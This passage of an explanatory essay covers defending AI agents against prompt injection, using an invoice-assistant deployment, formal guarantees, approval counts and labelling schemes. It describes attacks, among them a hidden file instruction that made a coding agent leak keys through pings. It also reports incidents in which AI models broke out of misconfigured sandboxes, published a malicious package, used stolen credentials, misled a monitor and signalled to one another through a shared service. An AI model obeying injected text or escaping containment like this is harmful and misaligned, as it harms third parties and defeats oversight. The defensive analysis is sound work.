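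Anyone who knows a customer's credentials can still fool the repaired desk. τ-bench, the benchmark behind the example, lets customers identify themselves by name and zip code, which a stranger may know. The reference agent would accept that stranger too, so relative robustness does not count this as a flaw.

### What Isabelle checked and what the models leave out

Dongol checked all of these definitions, theorems and verdicts in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The one exception is the Tensor Trust replay, which a script checks. The proofs are about formal models of the agents. The fence theorem covers every plan in Dongol's small planning language, but many of the catalogue's verdicts cover one small agent and one attack.

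The case studies also leave out parts of the real systems. The bank model has one injected payment, while the AgentDojo file also contains instructions for several smaller transfers. The EchoLeak model handles one email and one item of data, without the filters that the real attack evaded. The support desk model represents credentials as numbers and does not include a conversation.

More generally, the models omit injected instructions that run a whole program instead of making one call. Such a program could overwrite a variable with a secret, so that the plan's own permitted message sends the secret out. A fence on other tools would not stop this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that the fence still gives relative security if it also blocks the injected program's reads and the program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes. The models also exclude tools whose answers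 depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and language models whose choice of when to obey depends on a secret or on the monitor's replies.

The theory does not cover an ordinary agent loop in which the model chooses every call, because there is no fixed plan for the reference to follow. If a developer wrote a plan flexible enough to do whatever Jane's email says, relative integrity would rule out almost nothing, because for any sequence of calls, some email would lead the reference to make those calls.

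## Using the results to decide what to deploy

A company wants an assistant for the mailbox where suppliers send invoices and questions. The assistant can read emails, look up purchase orders and supplier records, reply to suppliers and make payments. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so every email is untrusted. The orders and records come from the company's staff, who treat them as trusted.

The company is considering three constraints. It could seal the assistant in a sandbox whose output only the finance team sees. It could require noninterference, so that emails cannot influence payments, supplier records or outgoing messages. Or it could hide the emails from the planner, which would write a program in advance. That program would be allowed to test the hidden values and pass them to tools.

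| Job | Sealed | Noninterference | Hidden emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the week's emails for the finance team | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Pay a bill that has no order, such as electricity | Impossible | Impossible | Possible, but the email sets the amount |
| Tell a supplier when the company will pay | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
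| Change a supplier's bank account on request | Impossible | Impossible | Possible, but a forged request also works |
| Do whatever else a supplier asks | Impossible | Impossible | Possible only if emails choose the actions |

The noninterference column follows from the basic result, since no single payment or reply is right for every email.

Managing the bank account is the hardest job because a genuine request and a forged one can look exactly alike, as with the refund email. No agent that sees only the email can handle both correctly.

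### Responding to an impossible task

Dropping a task makes sense when it covers few emails but many possible actions. "Whatever else a supplier asks" is one such task, and the assistant can forward those emails to staff instead.

Sometimes a narrower request removes the dependence on untrusted text. The assistant could pay the amount on the order once the warehouse records the delivery, instead of paying when an invoice arrives. The payee, amount and timing then come from the company's own records, so the task is possible even under noninterference. The drawback is that a supplier that had agreed a price change by email would receive the old price until somebody corrected the order.

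Trusting more sources also works, if the trust is deserved. For example, the electricity company could sign its bills. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, points out that a signature proves only who sent a bill.

Asking a person for approval helps only if that person has information the assistant lacks. A clerk who reads the same forged email is no better able to spot the forgery than the assistant is. For changes of bank account, the right response is therefore to have the clerk phone the supplier on the number already on file, which provides new evidence.

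For questions about payment dates, the planner could receive a few bits of information from an email, under a budget like Trident's. If it receives only the 3 bits needed to identify which of eight kinds of question the email contains, an attacker can at most trigger the wrong one of eight prepared replies. The assistant should send the reply only to the address on file, since the reply contains information about the supplier's account. This approach is poorly suited to payments, because a single false "yes" can release the money.

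The company could accept a measured risk on the electricity bill. If the assistant can pay only the account on file, up to $2,000 a month, a forged bill makes it overpay the real electricity company, which can refund the money.

### Counting approvals

A policy that required approval for everything would be safe in theory but too disruptive to use, so Kolluri and colleagues measure how often an agent has to interrupt someone. Their "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of approvals and endorsements needed across all the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks it completes with at most k interruptions per task.

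They argue that earlier evaluations made secure agents look worse than they were. Those evaluations allowed the secure agent no approvals, and compared it with an undefended agent that would normally ask before every consequential action. The following results on AgentDojo use GPT-5 and count the approvals for all the agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no approvals | At most one | Any number | Total approvals |
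|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about seven approvals for about 78 completed tasks. The gain depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than the 50.3% for FIDES, and needed three times as many approvals in total. It also cost 4 to 6 cents per task with that model, 4 to 10 times as much as the basic planner with labels.

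Part of the reduction in approvals comes from letting users endorse data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. For the invoice assistant, endorsing a supplier's monthly statement could release ten payments at once, even if the statement is forged and the user carelessly endorses it. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent option for secrets because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

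The measures assume that there is no attack and that the person approves every request. They show how much attention a design requires from that person, but not whether they would notice a forgery when tired.

### What can unblock a refused payment

Agents often keep proposing actions that the policy has already refused, as Kolluri and colleagues saw in most of their failed runs. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) work out in *APPA* which steps can succeed instead.

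In this system, the agent carries a label with two parts: the set of people who may see what it has read, and a trust level. Anything new it reads can shrink the set or lower the level, but never undo either change. Suppose the payment tool requires "trusted" and the agent has lost that level by reading a supplier's email in its main conversation. Reading the purchase order, the contract or the supplier's record might convince a person, but it cannot help the agent pass the check, because a requirement that fails at one label also fails at every lower label.

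What does help depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for the refusal | What can clear it |
|---|---|
| The information is too untrusted or too private for the call | A ruling on that exact call, an approved cleaning step, or a check that assigns a label to unlabelled data |
| A required earlier action is missing, such as recording the delivery | Performing that action, or a waiver |
| A forbidden earlier action has happened, such as paying the same invoice | Only a waiver |
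| The call would lower the agent's own label | Accepting the lower label, or making the call in a temporary copy of the conversation |

A ruling can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. Each ruling applies to one call and does not change the agent's label, so the next payment needs another ruling.

The temporary copy works much like LLMbda's fork. It prevents the problem if the agent opens the copy before reading the invoice. The copy returns a form with, say, an invoice number and an amount, and the main conversation keeps its label. The amount may still be false, so whoever sets the policy has to decide whether to treat the form's contents as trusted.

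Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a search will find a way to clear every obstacle if one exists among the steps the company has registered. It cannot find a solution outside that list, such as asking the bank to renew an expired credential.

They tested the system on 20 office workflows of their own design. With each of three models, it completed 88% to 90% of 200 runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. When they stopped giving GPT-5.6 Luna suggestions for clearing a refusal, its completion rate fell from 88% to 35%. When they removed temporary copies instead, it fell to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case. Many of the tasks left unfinished under a strict policy may therefore be due to agents failing to recover from refusals, which a developer can fix without weakening the policy. The evidence is limited because there were only 20 workflows, and repeated runs of the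 same workflow are not independent tests.

### Dividing the work among agents

The company could also give the emails to one agent and the payments to another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation, run without a language model, of how much splitting work this way reduces label creep. Each main task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, divided among 5 to 20 agents. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, which stuck to every agent that received or relayed the labeled information. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

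Layouts with direct links had the fewest affected calls. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where a coordinator relays the messages, than in a layout that linked exactly the agents that needed each other's results. It was 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 points higher in a ring. The agents in the middle pick up labels from messages that they only pass on.

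Adding agents also reduced the share of affected calls, but each link between agents is another channel to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents helped without adding links.

Across nine layouts, the share of affected calls correlated at −0.96 with density, the fraction of possible links that exist. That figure is less precise than it looks because five of the nine layouts were single random samples, and the one drawn with a link probability of 0.3 happened to be denser than the one drawn with 0.5.

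Even the ideal layout left many calls affected. For the invoice assistant, a separate email agent would keep the email's label away from jobs that don't need the email, such as paying rent. But if the payment agent needs an amount from the email, that amount carries the label in every layout. The company still has to endorse the amount or get it from another source.

### The case for limits outside the model

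*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The system should stay secure even if an attacker, a mistake or a bad goal leads the model to propose a harmful action. If the model decides what it may do, security depends on how it interprets ambiguous language. A small change to the input can change that interpretation, and an attacker can search for such changes.

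Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that used adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. These attacks got past a combination of two training methods 100% of the time and past 12 other defences with similar ease.

Rules outside the model have the further advantage that people can read them and check them against a specification. Also, if the enforcement works, tightening a rule never permits anything the old rule excluded, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

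Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this view into a test that a developer can apply in minutes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

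The invoice assistant has all three. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only emails from verified suppliers, though an attacker may have taken over a supplier's account. Removing B would leave the assistant without the order records. The company could restrict C by letting the assistant pay only trusted accounts or by having a person check each payment first. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could research on the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

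The rule is a useful first check, but it is much coarser than the theorems. For example, an assistant that can pay only accounts on file counts as restricting C, but a forged invoice can still make it pay the wrong amount. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and warns that designs that satisfy it can still fail, such as when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

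The hardest part of this approach is writing the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody can yet verify that a formal policy matches what a user meant in ordinary language. It describes an attack on Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. The developers had exempted "ping", which tests a network connection. An instruction hidden in a file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the web addresses it pinged, and the exemption let those pings run without approval.

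### The case for better-trained models

A model that ignores injected instructions can read every email and needs no list of permitted actions. It can handle unusual requests that no rule covers, and the company avoids the refusals, approvals and extra model calls that come with a strict architecture. If attacks almost never succeed, the tasks that a strict architecture blocks may be worth more than the losses it prevents.

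The measured rates have improved quickly, at least for some kinds of agent:

- In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, as VentureBeat reported from the system card, Anthropic's published safety assessment. When the model operated a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.
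- In June, according to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 gave a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.
- The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan.
- In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a comment quoted by Willison (2026).

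Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because frontier models now resist its injections without any defence.

However, a benchmark that models have beaten gives little information about new attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. The Opus 4.6 figures also show that some scenarios were far easier to attack than others. If each attempt had had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time, but even 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. A company can't assume that its own mailbox is one of the harder ones to attack.

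### Putting a price on the risk

Suppose a forged invoice tricks the model 0.41% of the time, the rate from the coding test, and each successful forgery can cost the company at most $2,000. The expected loss is then at most $8.20 per attempt. Paying staff 50 cents per invoice to approve 10,000 invoices a year would cost $5,000. Even if staff caught every forgery, their approval would save money only if attackers made more than about 610 attempts a year.

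A monitor outside the model enforces the $2,000 limit. Without that limit, a single forged invoice for $500,000 would cost as much as a century of approvals. And if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low attack rate can justify skipping approvals on small payments, but the company still needs the limit. In general, it seems right to use fixed rules to limit actions where one mistake could do serious damage, and to use the model's training to reduce how often those rules are needed.

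*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also supports combining the two kinds of defence. It objects to relying on the model alone to decide which actions are authorised.

### When the assumptions fail

A theorem about a sealed sandbox applies only if the sandbox is actually sealed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

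In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. This reasoning also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the transcript.

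Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody noticed the open connection for months, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January. A simple test before each run, such as trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defence, and that the model should behave well when other layers fail.

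The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a different cause. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but its agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages. The service could make outside requests for them, and agents in separate sandboxes could use it to leave messages for one another, which made it one of Lampson's storage channels. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

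The position paper argues that the failure does not show that containment is impossible, because the builders had left known kinds of gap open. This is its reply to people who conclude that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable model. The reply is fair, but it also concedes how hard it is to close every gap when containment relies on large, general-purpose services.

The invoice assistant's guarantee that money goes only to accounts on file assumes that emails cannot change the file. If a clerk updates bank accounts from emailed requests, a forged email can put an attacker's account on file. The monitor will then approve a payment to that account, as its rule allows.

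Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the conditions under which someone approved an action may also change before a delayed action is carried out. If a manager approves a payment on Monday and the supplier's record changes on Wednesday, the assistant should check the payment again before sending it on Friday.

### When the limit rarely matters

A correct theorem about the worst case can also make a constraint look more restrictive than it is. If 94% of invoices match an order, a rule that excludes the rest affects 6% of payments. WASP is an extreme case because all its tasks are data independent, so the limit excludes none of them.

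The opposite can happen too. Dongol's fence, which revokes the payment tool at the first untrusted read, would stop this assistant from paying any invoice it had read. Before choosing an architecture, the company can find out which case applies by sorting a few months of old emails into the six jobs.

A deployer should also ask whether it can change a result's premises. Ray's error frontier limits a judge that must spot fraudulent invoices from their text alone. Comparing each invoice with its order and delivery record gives the judge better evidence and moves the frontier.

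### What the company should state

Before it switches the assistant on, the company should write down what the assistant does and what protects it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so a list of its accounts and passwords is not enough. A short statement could look like this:

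| Item | Statement for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Task set | Summarise supplier emails, pay orders after delivery, pay the electricity bill, and answer eight kinds of question about payments |
| Trust labels | Orders, delivery records and supplier records are trusted, and only staff can change them. Emails, attachments and anything a model derives from them are untrusted |
| Guarantee | Whatever an email contains, the assistant pays only accounts on file, pays each order once and in the amount ordered, and spends at most $2,000 a month on electricity. This assumes that every payment goes through the monitor and that the trusted records are correct. It does not cover the accuracy of summaries or replies |
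| Excluded tasks | Changing bank accounts, paying other bills without an order, and any request outside the task set |
| Fallback | The assistant forwards the original email to the finance team. Staff confirm changes of bank account by phoning the number already on file. If the monitor is down, no payments go out |

The statement also needs a date and a list of the software versions it covers, because a security assessment holds only for a given set of components (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, 2025). If the company later lets suppliers edit their own records through a website, it can no longer trust those records, and the guarantee about accounts on file stops protecting its money.
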